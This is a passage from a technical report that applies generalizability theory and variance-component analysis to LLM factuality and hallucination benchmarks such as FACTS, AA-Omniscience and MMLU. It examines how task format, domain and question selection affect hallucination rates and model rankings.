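All the models answer the same questions, so a question's difficulty shifts every model's average by the same amount and doesn't affect the differences between them. Those differences come from each model's own effect, with variance σ²ₘ, and the average of its $n_q$ remainders, with variance σ²ₘq,ₑ/$n_q$. Adding these two variances and multiplying by $n_q$ gives the expected value of the first mean square, and the same reasoning gives the second.

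$$
E(MS_m)=\sigma^2_{mq,e}+n_q\sigma^2_m \qquad E(MS_q)=\sigma^2_{mq,e}+n_m\sigma^2_q \qquad E(MS_{mq})=\sigma^2_{mq,e}
$$

Solving for the components gives

$$
\hat\sigma^2_m=\frac{0.333-0.208}{5}=0.025 \qquad \hat\sigma^2_q=\frac{0.375-0.208}{4}=0.042 \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{mq,e}=0.208
$$

So luck accounts for 0.042 of the 0.067 variance between the four rates, and real differences account for 0.025. Stanford AIMS Lab derives the same equations for ones and zeros and assumes only that the models and questions are random samples, so the scores don't have to follow a normal distribution.

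### A small share can support a reliable ranking

The three components add up to 0.275, of which models hold 9%, questions 15% and the remainder 76%. A share of 9% sounds hopeless for a ranking, but it describes a single answer, and nobody ranks models on a single answer. Averaging over more questions shrinks the remainder and leaves the differences between models as they were:

$$
E\rho^2=\frac{0.025}{0.025+0.208/n_q}
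$$

This is 0.375 with 5 questions and 0.88 with 60. It takes 34 questions to reach 0.8.

In practice, the models' share of the variance is often much smaller. Suppose the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points around an average of 10%. A single answer then has a variance of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and differences between models account for 0.0009 of it, or 1%. Even so, about 400 questions are enough for an Eρ² of 0.8.

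A share therefore means little unless the reader knows what it is a share of. All three rows of this table are calculated from the components of the invented example.

| Share of the variance of | Models | Questions | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| one answer | 9% | 15% | 76% |
| an average over 5 questions | 33% | 11% | 56% |
| an average over 60 questions | 86% | 2% | 12% |

Published studies report variance in different units. Messing reports shares of the variance of an overall average. In the safety analysis, repeated runs contribute less than 0.5% of that variance, although Messing notes that run-to-run noise is large for a single item. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, run-to-run variation accounts for 6.7% of the variance of a single rating. Because the two percentages are shares of different variances, they don't show that runs matter more than ten times as much in the second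 study. Gringras used a third unit, estimating components from 80 proportions that each average many answers. To compare such studies, a reader needs the components themselves and the number of conditions behind each average.

### What one run per question leaves mixed

In the invented table, model C gave a false answer to question 2 and model D, the least reliable model overall, did not. C might get this question wrong every time, which would be an interaction between model and question. Or C might get it right nine times out of ten and have happened to get it wrong this time, which would be noise. With one answer per cell, no calculation can separate the two, so the component of 0.208 contains both.

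If a model has probability P of answering a question falsely, the noise in a single answer has variance P(1 − P). We can estimate this noise from a second run, because two answers to the same prompt differ with probability 2P(1 − P), twice that variance. We therefore estimate the noise component as half the share of cells in which the two answers differ. If a second run of the invented study changed 20% of the answers, the noise would be about 0.10 and the interaction about 0.108.

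The split makes no difference for a test with one run per question, since adding questions shrinks both parts equally. It matters when deciding whether to rerun the test, because reruns reduce only the noise. With these figures and 34 questions, running each question a second time would raise Eρ² from 0.80 to 0.84. Adding 34 new questions instead, which requires the same number of answers, would raise it to 0.89.

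Tests with the same average score can differ a lot in how much results vary between questions and between repeated runs of the same question. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. Models were more consistent on each question, but varied more between questions, when asked about small tables of data than when asked whether arguments were valid. Repeated runs would therefore improve the precision of the score more on the argument task.

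The same problem arises in a larger study. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analyses 14,400 automated essay scores, one for each combination of 300 writers, two tasks, six text encoders and four scoring methods. It estimates 15 variance components, and the last still combines the four-way interaction with noise.

### When the table has gaps

The mean-square equations assume that every model answered every question equally often. The partly crossed design for 12 models is meant to break this assumption, because each fact appears in only two of the four wordings and only 12 facts get a second run.

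Restricted maximum likelihood, or REML, can handle such gaps. Any proposed set of components implies how alike two answers should be. Two answers from the same model share σ²ₘ, two answers to the same question share σ²q, and two answers that differ in both share nothing. A program searches for the components that make the observed pattern most probable. Plain maximum likelihood slightly underestimates the variances because it treats the overall average as known, when it is estimated from the same data. Dividing by *n* instead of *n* − 1 has the same effect on an ordinary variance. The "restricted" version corrects for this.

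The usual software is lme4, a package for the statistical language R, which Bates, Mächler and colleagues (2014) present in *Fitting Linear Mixed-Effects Models using lme4*. The invented study needs one line:

```
lmer(false ~ 1 + (1 | model) + (1 | question), data = answers)
```

The data have one row per answer, and `false` is 1 or 0. The program estimates one variance component for each term in parentheses and reports the remainder as the residual. For the invented table it gives the same 0.025, 0.042 and 0.208, because REML and the mean squares agree when the table has no gaps and no estimate is negative. With a second run, the analyst adds `(1 | model:question)` for the interaction. For a random facet such as wording, the analyst adds `(1 | wording)` and `(1 | model:wording)`. A fixed facet such as format is added without parentheses, as `+ format`, with `(1 | model:format)` for its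 interaction with the models.

REML can separate two variance components only if the data include pairs of observations that share one grouping without always sharing the other. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) give this practical rule in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, where they analysed 29,923 pass-or-fail results from 54 models on nine benchmarks for agents. Each model worked through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. Of the 13 scaffolds, 11 appeared on only one benchmark, so their results alone cannot show whether a scaffold is good in general or just suits that benchmark. Separating these effects depends on the other two scaffolds.

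The partly crossed design is sound by this rule because its second runs give 864 pairs of answers that share a model, fact, format and wording and differ only in the run.

### Percentage points or log-odds

A linear model such as the one `lmer` fits treats ones and zeros as ordinary measurements, so it can predict impossible rates. Model D's rate of false answers is 30 points above average and question 5's is 50 points above, so adding both effects to the average predicts that D answers question 5 falsely 130% of the time. The residual variance also depends on how likely an answer is to be false. It is 0.25 for an answer with a 50% chance of being false and about 0.05 for one with a 5% chance. *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement* (Rast and Clayson, 2026) points out that classic generalizability theory assumes equal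 residual variance in all conditions, and extends the theory with a model that lets this variance differ between people and conditions.

A logistic mixed model avoids impossible predictions by adding up the effects on the log-odds scale:

$$
\log\frac{P_{mq}}{1-P_{mq}}=\mu+\nu_m+\nu_q+\nu_{mq}
$$

In lme4, the analyst replaces `lmer` with `glmer` and adds `family = binomial`, which by default models the log-odds of a correct answer. Log-odds can be any real number, and each value converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

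Equal changes in log-odds can be unequal changes in percentage points. Suppose a harder set of questions raises one model's error rate from 5% to 10% and another's from 50% to 68%. Both increases are about 0.75 in log-odds, so there is no interaction between model and question set on that scale. There is an interaction in percentage points, because the first model's error rate rises by 5 points and the second's by 18.

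The precision of an estimated error rate also depends on the scale. With 100 equally difficult questions, a rate of 2% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and a rate of 50% has one of 5 points. In log-odds, the standard errors are 0.71 and 0.20. The low rate is therefore measured more precisely in percentage points but much less precisely in log-odds. We can estimate it to within a few percentage points, but we can hardly distinguish a model that errs 2% of the time from one that errs twice as often.

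Shares of variance also change with the scale. A logistic model doesn't estimate a residual variance, so analysts who want shares that add up to 100% use the variance of the standard logistic distribution, π²/3 (about 3.29), in its place. Hardy and colleagues analyzed the same results on both scales for SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark on which every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks. The residual held 58% of the variance in the linear analysis and 15% in the logistic one, while the share for tasks rose from 24% to 77%.

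Variance components in percentage points are the natural choice for planning a test whose result will be a rate, such as a hallucination rate. A single right-or-wrong answer is as noisy on that scale as a linear analysis indicates. Hardy and colleagues conclude that linear analyses of pass-or-fail scores understate the named sources and overstate the noise, but that conclusion applies to log-odds. They switch to the scale of the observed scores when they calculate Φ. A logistic analysis is a useful check, especially when rates are close to 0 or 100%. In Messing's analysis of the benchmark MMLU, questions were the largest source of variance on both scales.

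Logistic models can also be used to estimate accuracy. NIST fitted them to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks and got estimates similar to simple averages, but with narrower confidence intervals. This method requires more assumptions about how question difficulty varies.

### Bayesian estimates

REML returns the single most probable set of components. A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, which is a distribution of the values the analyst considers plausible for each component. It produces a range of values for each component and for anything calculated from the components, such as Eρ².

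Hardy and colleagues prefer Bayesian logistic models for leaderboards with many gaps, but also analysed the same data in other ways. The table gives some of their estimates as percentages of total variance. GAIA and AssistantBench test general assistants, each with two scaffolds.

| Method | SciCode: tasks | SciCode: remainder | GAIA: scaffolds | AssistantBench: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, REML | 23.5 | 58.4 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
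| Linear, Bayesian | 23.2 | 55.3 | 47.1 | 0.3 |
| Logistic, likelihood | 76.6 | 15.0 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Logistic, Bayesian | 71.8 | 10.5 | 19.4 | 2.4 |

The SciCode estimates differ because of the scale, and it hardly matters whether the analysis is Bayesian. For GAIA's scaffolds, the estimates differ because of the prior. Two scaffolds provide very little information about how much scaffolds vary in general, so the result depends on what the analyst assumed beforehand. The 47% is probably an artefact of the prior, which puts half its weight on standard deviations above 1.9. That is reasonable for log-odds, but the standard deviation of rates between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5. An analyst who fits a Bayesian linear model to right-or-wrong answers should choose a much narrower prior.

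Hardy and colleagues advise running several methods and checking whether they agree on which sources of variance are largest. If they don't, the benchmark lacks the data to determine which are largest.

### Negative estimates and facets with few conditions

Subtracting one mean square from another can give a negative estimate, although a variance can't be negative. If all four models in the invented study had given the same number of false answers, the mean square for models would be zero and the estimated component for models would be minus one fifth of the remainder. The usual practice, which *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* follows, is to set negative estimates to zero before calculating the coefficients. lme4 never estimates a variance below zero, and it warns of a "singular fit" when an estimate is zero.

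An estimate of zero means that the data show no more variation than luck would produce. It is weak evidence that the models are equal, especially in a small study. The zeros for AssistantBench come from 18 models and 33 tasks, and the Bayesian logistic analysis of the same results is consistent with some differences between the models. The standard likelihood-ratio test gives p-values that are too large when testing whether a component is zero, because zero is the lowest value a component can take. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the corrected reference distribution, which for a single component amounts to halving the p-value.

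Facets with few conditions are a bigger problem, because more answers don't solve it. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* estimates variance components from 7,200 simulated ratings. Its estimate of run-to-run variation is 0.108, with an interval from 0.104 to 0.112, but its estimate for differences in graders' severity is 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136, because there are only three graders. A variance estimated from three values has two degrees of freedom, and under normality that alone gives a 95% interval from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate.

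A study usually has fewer models than any other condition. Gringras estimated an Eρ² of 0.251 from five models, and resampling the models gave an interval from 0 to 0.879. In the invented study, the usual formula for normally distributed scores gives a 95% interval of 0 to 0.96 for Eρ² with five questions. The figure of 34 questions for an Eρ² of 0.8 therefore illustrates the calculation but is too uncertain to plan a test around.

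*Which method is optimal for estimating variance components and their variability* notes that Brennan called the variability of estimated components an "Achilles heel" of generalizability theory. Using more wordings is an easy way to reduce this variability, and *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends six to ten. Usable graders are harder to find, and evaluators who have only two or three can treat them as fixed.

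### What to report

A G-study report should give every component as a variance, not only as a percentage, along with its interval and the number of conditions used to estimate it. The report should also state whether the unit is a single answer or an average, which scale and estimation method the analysts used, and what priors they chose if the analysis was Bayesian. It should list which facets were fixed, which estimates the analysts set to zero, and which interactions the remainder contains. If the evaluators publish the table of ones and zeros, with labels for model, question, format, wording, grader and run, anyone can redo the analysis with another scale or method.

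## How much of the rate comes from the task format?

The best public data for a first estimate come from FACTS, a leaderboard on which Google tests the same models on four kinds of factual task. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reports scores for 15 models. Accuracy differed a lot between tasks, and models that did well on one task often did badly on another. The tasks differ in their questions as well as their format, so measuring the effect of format requires studies that ask for the same facts in two formats.

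### The four FACTS tasks

| Task | Questions | An answer counts as accurate if | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 2,104 | it matches the reference answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro, three times |
| With search | 1,884 | it matches the reference answer | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| From a document | 1,719 | the document supports every claim and the answer meets the request | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 |
| About an image | 1,522 | it covers the essential facts and contradicts none | an automated grader |

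The memory questions ask for a single fact, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five freely downloadable models all answered wrongly. Most of the search questions take several steps. One asks for the month in 2017 when the European Medicines Agency granted a certain status to a drug identified only by its database number. Every model uses the same search engine.

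In the document task, the model writes a long answer using only the text it receives. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring, which the current version keeps. The whole answer counts as inaccurate if it contains a single unsupported claim or is evasive. For example, if the user asks why a company's revenue fell and the model replies only that the company faced challenges, the reply fails even though the document supports it.

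Google DeepMind (2025) released 3,513 of the questions. Kaggle, a data-science competition platform, keeps the rest private and runs the leaderboard. According to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest average on the leaderboard on 25 March 2026, at 67.7%, while GPT-5.2 scored highest on documents and Gemini 2.5 Pro on images.

### Three components from 60 scores

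Cheng and colleagues average each model's four accuracies into one score but don't split the variance. The calculation below, which is original to this report, splits it by applying the mean-square method to the table of 15 models and four tasks. This summary of the table shows how different the tasks are.

| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between models | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
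| From memory | 40.1% | 19.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, 76.4% | Grok 4 Fast, 15.8% |
| With search | 69.5% | 6.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 83.8% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 60.0% |
| From a document | 55.6% | 13.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 74.2% | o4 mini, 29.3% |
| About an image | 36.8% | 8.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46.9% | Grok 4 Fast, 17.7% |

The mean squares are 309.9 for models, 3,424.7 for tasks and 113.1 for the remainder. With t for task, the components in squared percentage points are

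$$
\hat\sigma^2_m=\frac{309.9-113.1}{4}=49.2 \qquad \hat\sigma^2_t=\frac{3424.7-113.1}{15}=220.8 \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{mt,e}=113.1
$$

Models account for 13% of the variance, tasks for 58% and the remainder for 30%. This is the variance of an average over more than 1,500 questions, not of a single answer.

Because the task component is large, a model's accuracy on one task is a poor guide to its accuracy on others. If the four tasks are a random sample of factual tasks, an estimate of general accuracy has a standard error of 18 percentage points when it is based on one task and 9 when it is based on all four.

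The task component doesn't affect how models rank, but the remainder does, and the remainder (113.1) is more than twice the model component (49.2). The generalizability coefficient Eρ² is 49.2/(49.2 + 113.1) = 0.30 for one task and 0.63 for all four. Reaching 0.8 would take about ten such tasks.

Adding questions to each task would barely raise Eρ². Cheng and colleagues give a 95% interval for each score, typically about 2 points either side, or 3.5 points for images. These intervals correspond to an average variance of about 1.6, so the choice of questions within each task explains at most about that much of the 113.1. Even an unlimited number of questions would raise Eρ² for the four tasks only from 0.63 to 0.64.

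Two models with similar overall scores can differ widely on individual task formats. OpenAI's o3 averages 52.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 50.4%, but o3 scores higher when answering from memory (57.1% to 30.7%) and Flash scores higher when working from documents (69.9% to 36.2%). A company that used the memory scores to choose between them for summarizing its files would pick the wrong model.

If someone cares only about these four tasks, the tasks can be treated as fixed. Question sampling is then the only error the intervals show, and the coefficient for the average score is much higher, above 0.99. The FACTS ranking is therefore precise for performance on FACTS but only a rough guide to factual reliability in general.

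### What else differs between the tasks

The 58% includes more than the effect of format, because the tasks also differ in their questions, graders and scoring rules. If Cheng and colleagues had picked easier questions for the memory task, the average there would be higher and the task component might be smaller. Question selection may also have affected particular models. The researchers removed search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and Flash then had the lowest search score of the 15 models. This may be a coincidence, but such a filter can create an apparent interaction between model and task.

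Four tasks are also too few to estimate how much tasks vary. Under the usual normal assumptions, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from four values runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it. The interval for the Eρ² of 0.63 runs from about 0.2 to 0.86, so the number of tasks needed to reach 0.8 could be as low as 3 or higher than 60.

The memory task has by far the largest spread between models, so it contributes much of both the component for models and the remainder. Without it, the component for models falls from 49 to 22, the remainder from 113 to 71, and Eρ² for a single task from 0.30 to 0.24. A single task ranks models poorly with or without the memory task, but the size of each component depends on whether it is included.

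Claude 4.5 Sonnet's published search accuracy is 74.5% in the main results but 69.8% in the detailed results. This discrepancy matters less, because using the lower figure changes no share by more than one percentage point.

### Accuracy and hallucination rate

FACTS counts declined questions as not correct, so subtracting a model's accuracy from 100% does not give its hallucination rate. When answering from memory, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast both got about 16% of questions right, but GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% and Grok 4 Fast declined 14.4%. GPT-5 mini therefore gave false answers to about 16% of all questions, and Grok 4 Fast to about 70%.

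Cheng and colleagues report how often each model declined in the memory and search tasks, which is enough to calculate the hallucination rate over all questions. The rate averages 43% from memory and 16% with search. Its variance components are 36 for models, 337 for tasks and 120 for the remainder. The Eρ² for one task is 0.23, compared with 0.31 for accuracy on the same two tasks. Hallucination rates thus seem to depend on the task at least as much as accuracy does, although two tasks are too few to settle the comparison.

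Rankings by hallucination rate can also reverse between tasks. Claude 4.5 Opus gave false answers to 56% of the memory questions and GPT-4.1 to 45%. With search, the rates were 10% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 32% for GPT-4.1.

### The same facts in short and long answers

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) asked 16 models for the same facts in two ways, to separate format from content. The researchers took 600 topics from Wikipedia, half popular and half obscure. For each topic, a language model wrote five short questions and one long query asking for all five facts, and the researchers checked the questions by hand. The tested models answered the short questions one at a time, in one sentence each, and the long query separately.

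Most models got 30–50% of the facts right in either format, and nearly all did better on short questions. Almost every model got the same verdict in both formats on 73–78% of facts. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since a model with 40% accuracy in each format would get the same verdict on 52% of facts even if its results in the two formats were independent (0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52). For every model, more than half of the agreement came from facts it got wrong in both formats.

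Grading errors make the two formats look less consistent than they are. The grader agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones. If each disagreement was an independent mistake by the grader, grading errors alone would make the two formats' verdicts differ for 12% of facts. The verdicts differed for about 25% of facts, but under this assumption the format itself changed the outcome for about 17%.

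All 16 models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The agreement was similar across these sizes, and ul Islam and colleagues conclude that this level of consistency is an intrinsic property of modern models. That conclusion is too broad for the data, because the study included no large models.

### Do errors accumulate in long answers?

In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Ul Islam and colleagues suggest that having to meet several requests at once makes each successive fact harder for a model to retrieve. Part of the fall probably happened because the first facts were easier than the later ones, since 51.3% is higher than most of the models' overall scores on short questions.

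Errors also came in runs. Models got the next fact right 57% of the time after four correct facts in a row, but only 24% of the time after three errors in a row. The researchers take this as evidence of momentum, including "snowballing", in which a model supports one false claim with others.

Differences between topics could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gets 60% of facts right on half the topics and 20% on the other half, and each answer within a topic is independent of the ones before it. After four correct answers, the topic is almost certainly an easy one, so the next answer is right 60% of the time. After three errors, the topic is probably hard, and the next answer is right 24% of the time. These figures nearly match the real ones, even though earlier answers have no effect on later ones in this example. A better test would insert a false statement early in an answer and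 compare the rest of it with the rest of an answer that begins correctly.

There is little evidence of a large snowball effect in work on research agents, which search the web in many steps and then write a report. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 100 tasks chosen because they tend to provoke hallucinations. Between 22% and 32% of the agents' claims had no support in the recorded evidence or cited the wrong source. For the five agents whose actions the researchers could check, fewer than 2% of actions built on an earlier false claim. Zhan and colleagues still name this propagation as a major cause of failure. Their measure covers actions such as the next search, so it would miss a false sentence in the report that leads to another.

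Long answers have higher hallucination rates even without snowballing, because they contain more claims. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, 33% of answers with 20 claims will contain at least one false claim, as will 64% of answers with 50 claims. The document task in FACTS counts errors per answer, so a model that writes more can score lower even if each of its claims is just as reliable. An evaluator who compares short and long answers should also report the share of claims that are false.

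### The same facts with and without options

Removing the options from a multiple-choice question usually lowers accuracy considerably. In the format check by Suzgun and colleagues, six chatbots answered 86.9% of news questions correctly with five options and 70–71% without them. The loss ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini.

In this study, format had a strong effect on the rate but a weak one on the ranking. The six chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats. The gap between the two formats' averages corresponds to a format component of about 130 squared points. With two formats, the model × format component is half the variance of the chatbots' losses from one format to the other. Because the losses were between 11 and 22 points, this component is at most about 20 squared points, compared with 113 for the remainder in FACTS.

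Results were less reassuring for other models and questions. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) removed the options from two science and general-knowledge benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. They excluded more than half of the questions, keeping only those that two people judged specific enough to have a single answer without options. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by over 20 points, and several models changed rank by statistically significant margins. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the rankings, while some open-weight models dropped markedly.

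The two studies are compatible. Suzgun and colleagues compared a few chatbots that differed widely in accuracy, so a change of format could lower some scores more than others without changing the order. Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models, many of them close together, and unequal losses could change that order more easily. A buyer comparing similar models should therefore test them in the format the buyer will use.

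Two formats can also give similar average accuracy but disagree about individual questions. On a set of mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues showed a model one option at a time and asked whether that option was correct. The model's estimated accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% it got with free answers. But the verdicts on individual problems agreed with the true ones at only 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the model was passing and failing partly different problems in the two formats.

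### Guessing and recognition

Some of the advantage of multiple choice is luck. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among c options will get

$$
k+\frac{1-k}{c}
$$

of them right. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, k was about 0.71 and c was 5, so guessing would raise accuracy to about 77%. The actual figure was 87%. Random guessing explains only about 6 of the 16 points.

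Guessing raises accuracy more when a question has fewer options. *ReactBench* (2026), a test of hallucinations about images, found accuracies of 59–67% on yes/no questions and 19–28% on short answers. If the models guessed at random whenever they didn't know, they knew 18–34% of the yes/no answers, which is close to the short-answer results. This is only a rough check, because answering yes or no also requires less than describing what is in a picture. Accuracy also depends on how exact the answer has to be. When models counted many objects, accuracy was 24% if they had to give the exact number and 51% if the answer only had to fall in the right interval.

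Options also help a model that has reached a wrong answer. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) gives models the same problems in two formats, one where they choose an option and one where they write code to calculate the answer. Accuracy was 30–45 points higher with options, and 12–27 points higher after correcting for chance and removing problems with faulty answer keys. Models often calculated a wrong value and then picked the nearest option, sometimes after stating that their value was not on the list. The grader would mark such an answer correct, but a user who asked the question without options would get a wrong number.

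Some multiple-choice options contain clues to the right answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time on version 2 of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, where guessing would give 50%. On MMLU-Pro it reached 41%, where guessing would give 10%. These results show that the clues exist, but not that models use them in ordinary tests. The same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro without the special training.

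The remaining advantage probably comes from recognition, which is easier than recall. A model may be unable to produce a name and still identify it among four others. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), in which five models answered the same questions about long audio recordings in both formats, gives an idea of how common this is. The verdicts below exclude the 39% of answer pairs in which the free answer was partly correct.

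| | Free answer right | Free answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice right | 21% | 19% |
| Multiple choice wrong | 6% | 15% |

Nearly half of the correct choices in the table came from models that failed the same question without options. Some of these were lucky guesses. Options can also mislead models. In the opposite cell, which holds 6% of cases, models answered correctly without options but chose wrongly with them. On one question about the content of a recording, all five models answered correctly without options, but four chose a more dramatic wrong option from the list.

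### Room to decline

Most of these studies report accuracy, which is usually higher when the model is given answer options. But options can also raise the hallucination rate, because many multiple-choice tests don't let a model decline to answer. For example, suppose two hypothetical models each know 40% of the answers, but one declines whenever it doesn't know and the other always makes something up. On a four-option test with no way to decline, both have to guess when they don't know.

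| False answers as a share of all questions | Short answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Model that declines when unsure | 0% | 45% |
| Model that never declines | 60% | 45% |

Moving from short answers to multiple choice raises one model's hallucination rate by 45 points and lowers the other's by 15. The two models look equally reliable in multiple choice, although one never gives a false answer when it can decline to answer.

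*Investigating Symbolic Triggers of Hallucination in Gemma Models Across HaluEval and TruthfulQA* found that three Gemma models hallucinated more often in multiple choice than in plain question answering, contrary to the usual pattern. Forced guessing may partly explain this result. The difference was largest for the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, so trouble handling a list of options is another possible cause. Giving the models an "I don't know" option would help distinguish the two explanations.

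## How much comes from the domain and the choice of questions?

Even within a single format, a hallucination rate depends on the subject of the questions and on which questions the evaluator happened to pick. If every model makes more errors in law than in health (a domain effect), a test with more law questions gives higher rates but the same ranking. If one model is unusually weak in law (an interaction between model and domain), its rank depends on how much law the test contains.

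Questions also differ within a domain. Jackson and colleagues give two examples from law: which Privy Council case of 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and which Arkansas county contained the farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*. A model could easily answer only one of them correctly.

### Results by domain in AA-Omniscience

The 6,000 questions of AA-Omniscience cover business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these six domains partly because they account for 44% of US wages.

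Among the 36 models in the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score (correct minus incorrect answers) in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues conclude that buyers should choose a model by its results in their own domain.

That advice is sensible, but a change of leader between domains is weak evidence that models specialize. Only three models had an overall net score above zero, and the highest was 4.8, so the top three were within 5 points of each other. If three models were equally good in every domain and chance decided which came first, all three would lead at least one of the six domains 74% of the time. Differences of a few points are also likely to arise by chance, because with 1,000 questions in a domain, a net score like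 that of Claude 4.1 Opus has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

Grok 4 Fast ranked 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. This nine-place difference is more suggestive, but it may amount to only a few points if the models in the middle of the table have similar scores.

Variance components would show how large these effects are, but nobody can calculate them from the published results. Both the paper and the current leaderboard from Artificial Analysis present domain results as a chart, coloured from red for the lowest score in each domain to green for the highest. Because every domain gets the same range of colours, readers can't tell from the chart which domains are harder, or whether the models in a domain are 5 points apart or 50. A table with the number of correct, partially correct, incorrect and declined answers for each model and domain would be enough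 to estimate all three components.

The original public question set is too small to estimate rates precisely by domain or topic. It had 600 questions, or about 100 per domain and 14 per topic. For a rate of 35%, the standard errors are about 5 percentage points for a domain and 13 for a topic. Jackson and colleagues warn against relying on domain results from this set.

### Messing's analysis of MMLU

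The best figures for the effect of individual questions come from Messing's analysis of MMLU, in which three models answered the same 200 questions with several wordings and decoding settings.

| Source | Share of the variance of the estimated average |
|---|---|
| Differences between questions within a category | 72.2% |
| Differences between categories | 7.7% |
| Question × model | 10.5% |
| Model | 6.7% |
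| All prompt terms together | 2.7% |

In log-odds, the share for questions was 71.4% and the share for prompt terms 6.1%.

The first two rows add up to about 80%, which Messing treats as variance that more questions would reduce. Categories account for only about a tenth of it, so the category of an MMLU question does little to predict how hard the question is.

These figures describe accuracy on a general-knowledge test. A hallucination rate could behave differently, especially if models are allowed to decline to answer. The figures also describe only the uncertainty in the three models' average accuracy. Another 200 questions would give a different average, mainly because some questions are harder for all three models. This shared difficulty affects the average but not the ranking of the models.

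A ranking depends on how the model term compares with the question × model term. The calculation below, which is original to this report, sets the variance of the overall average to 100 units, so each share is a number of units out of 100.

- Averaging over three models divides the question × model variance by 3. For a single model's average, this source therefore contributes 3 × 10.5 = 31.5 units.
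- Messing also divides the variance between the models by 3, so that variance is 3 × 6.7 = 20.1 units. Messing's formula for it divides the sum of squares by the number of models. Dividing by one less, as is usual for a sample, gives 30.2.

If the three models were equally good, their averages would still have a variance of about 31.5, because each model would happen to suit some of the 200 questions better than others. The actual variance was 30.2, so these results give no good reason to rank any of the models above another, even though each model answered every question 96 times. Three models are too few for a precise comparison, and a wider range of models would probably give a clearer ranking.

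AA-Omniscience tests such a range. When Artificial Analysis launched the current edition in October 2026, the net scores of 86 models on the public questions correlated at 0.991 with their scores on the private ones. This suggests that new questions written in the same way would hardly change the broad order of the models. The correlation may be somewhat too high, because for the original edition Jackson and colleagues picked public questions on which models' results matched those on the full set. A high correlation across 86 models also doesn't show that the top three are in the right order.

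### How benchmarks filter for difficulty

Benchmark developers seldom take a random sample of questions. They usually remove the easy ones, so that good models don't all score near 100%.

To build the memory task of FACTS, Cheng and colleagues started with questions that reflected the interests of many users and kept those on the least frequent topics, because popular topics tend to be easier. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question with a search tool, and the researchers kept only questions where a Wikipedia page supported the model's answer. They then discarded every question that any of five open-weight (freely downloadable) models got right without search. Finally, three people checked each remaining question and answer.

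For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer. They tried each question on models from many leading companies and used the results to make the set hard enough, but they give no numerical cut-off. Their question-writing system also removed or rewrote unclear questions. For example, it removed one about when the documentation for the programming language Python was last modified, because the answer depended on a particular source and the question didn't test knowledge of the subject.

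Filtering questions can make equally accurate models score differently. Suppose models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both are right on 500, only A is right on 100, only B is right on another 100, and both are wrong on 300.

| Questions kept | Number | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Those A got wrong | 400 | 0% | 25% |
| Those at least one model got wrong | 500 | 20% | 20% |
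| Those both models got wrong | 300 | 0% | 0% |

Filtering against A alone puts A 25 points behind B. An analyst who didn't know about the filter would count this gap as a difference in reliability. In practice A would score a little above zero, because a model sometimes gets a question right on a second attempt. Filtering against both models in the same way treats them equally.

For this reason, Cheng and colleagues used open-weight models that the leaderboard doesn't rank. This protection is incomplete if a ranked model learned from much the same data as one of the five, because the two will tend to fail on the same questions. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro to supply the first answers could have the opposite effect. It favours questions that this model can answer with search, and those questions may also suit Gemini models without search. Gemini models did take the top two places on the memory task,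 but that may be because they know more.

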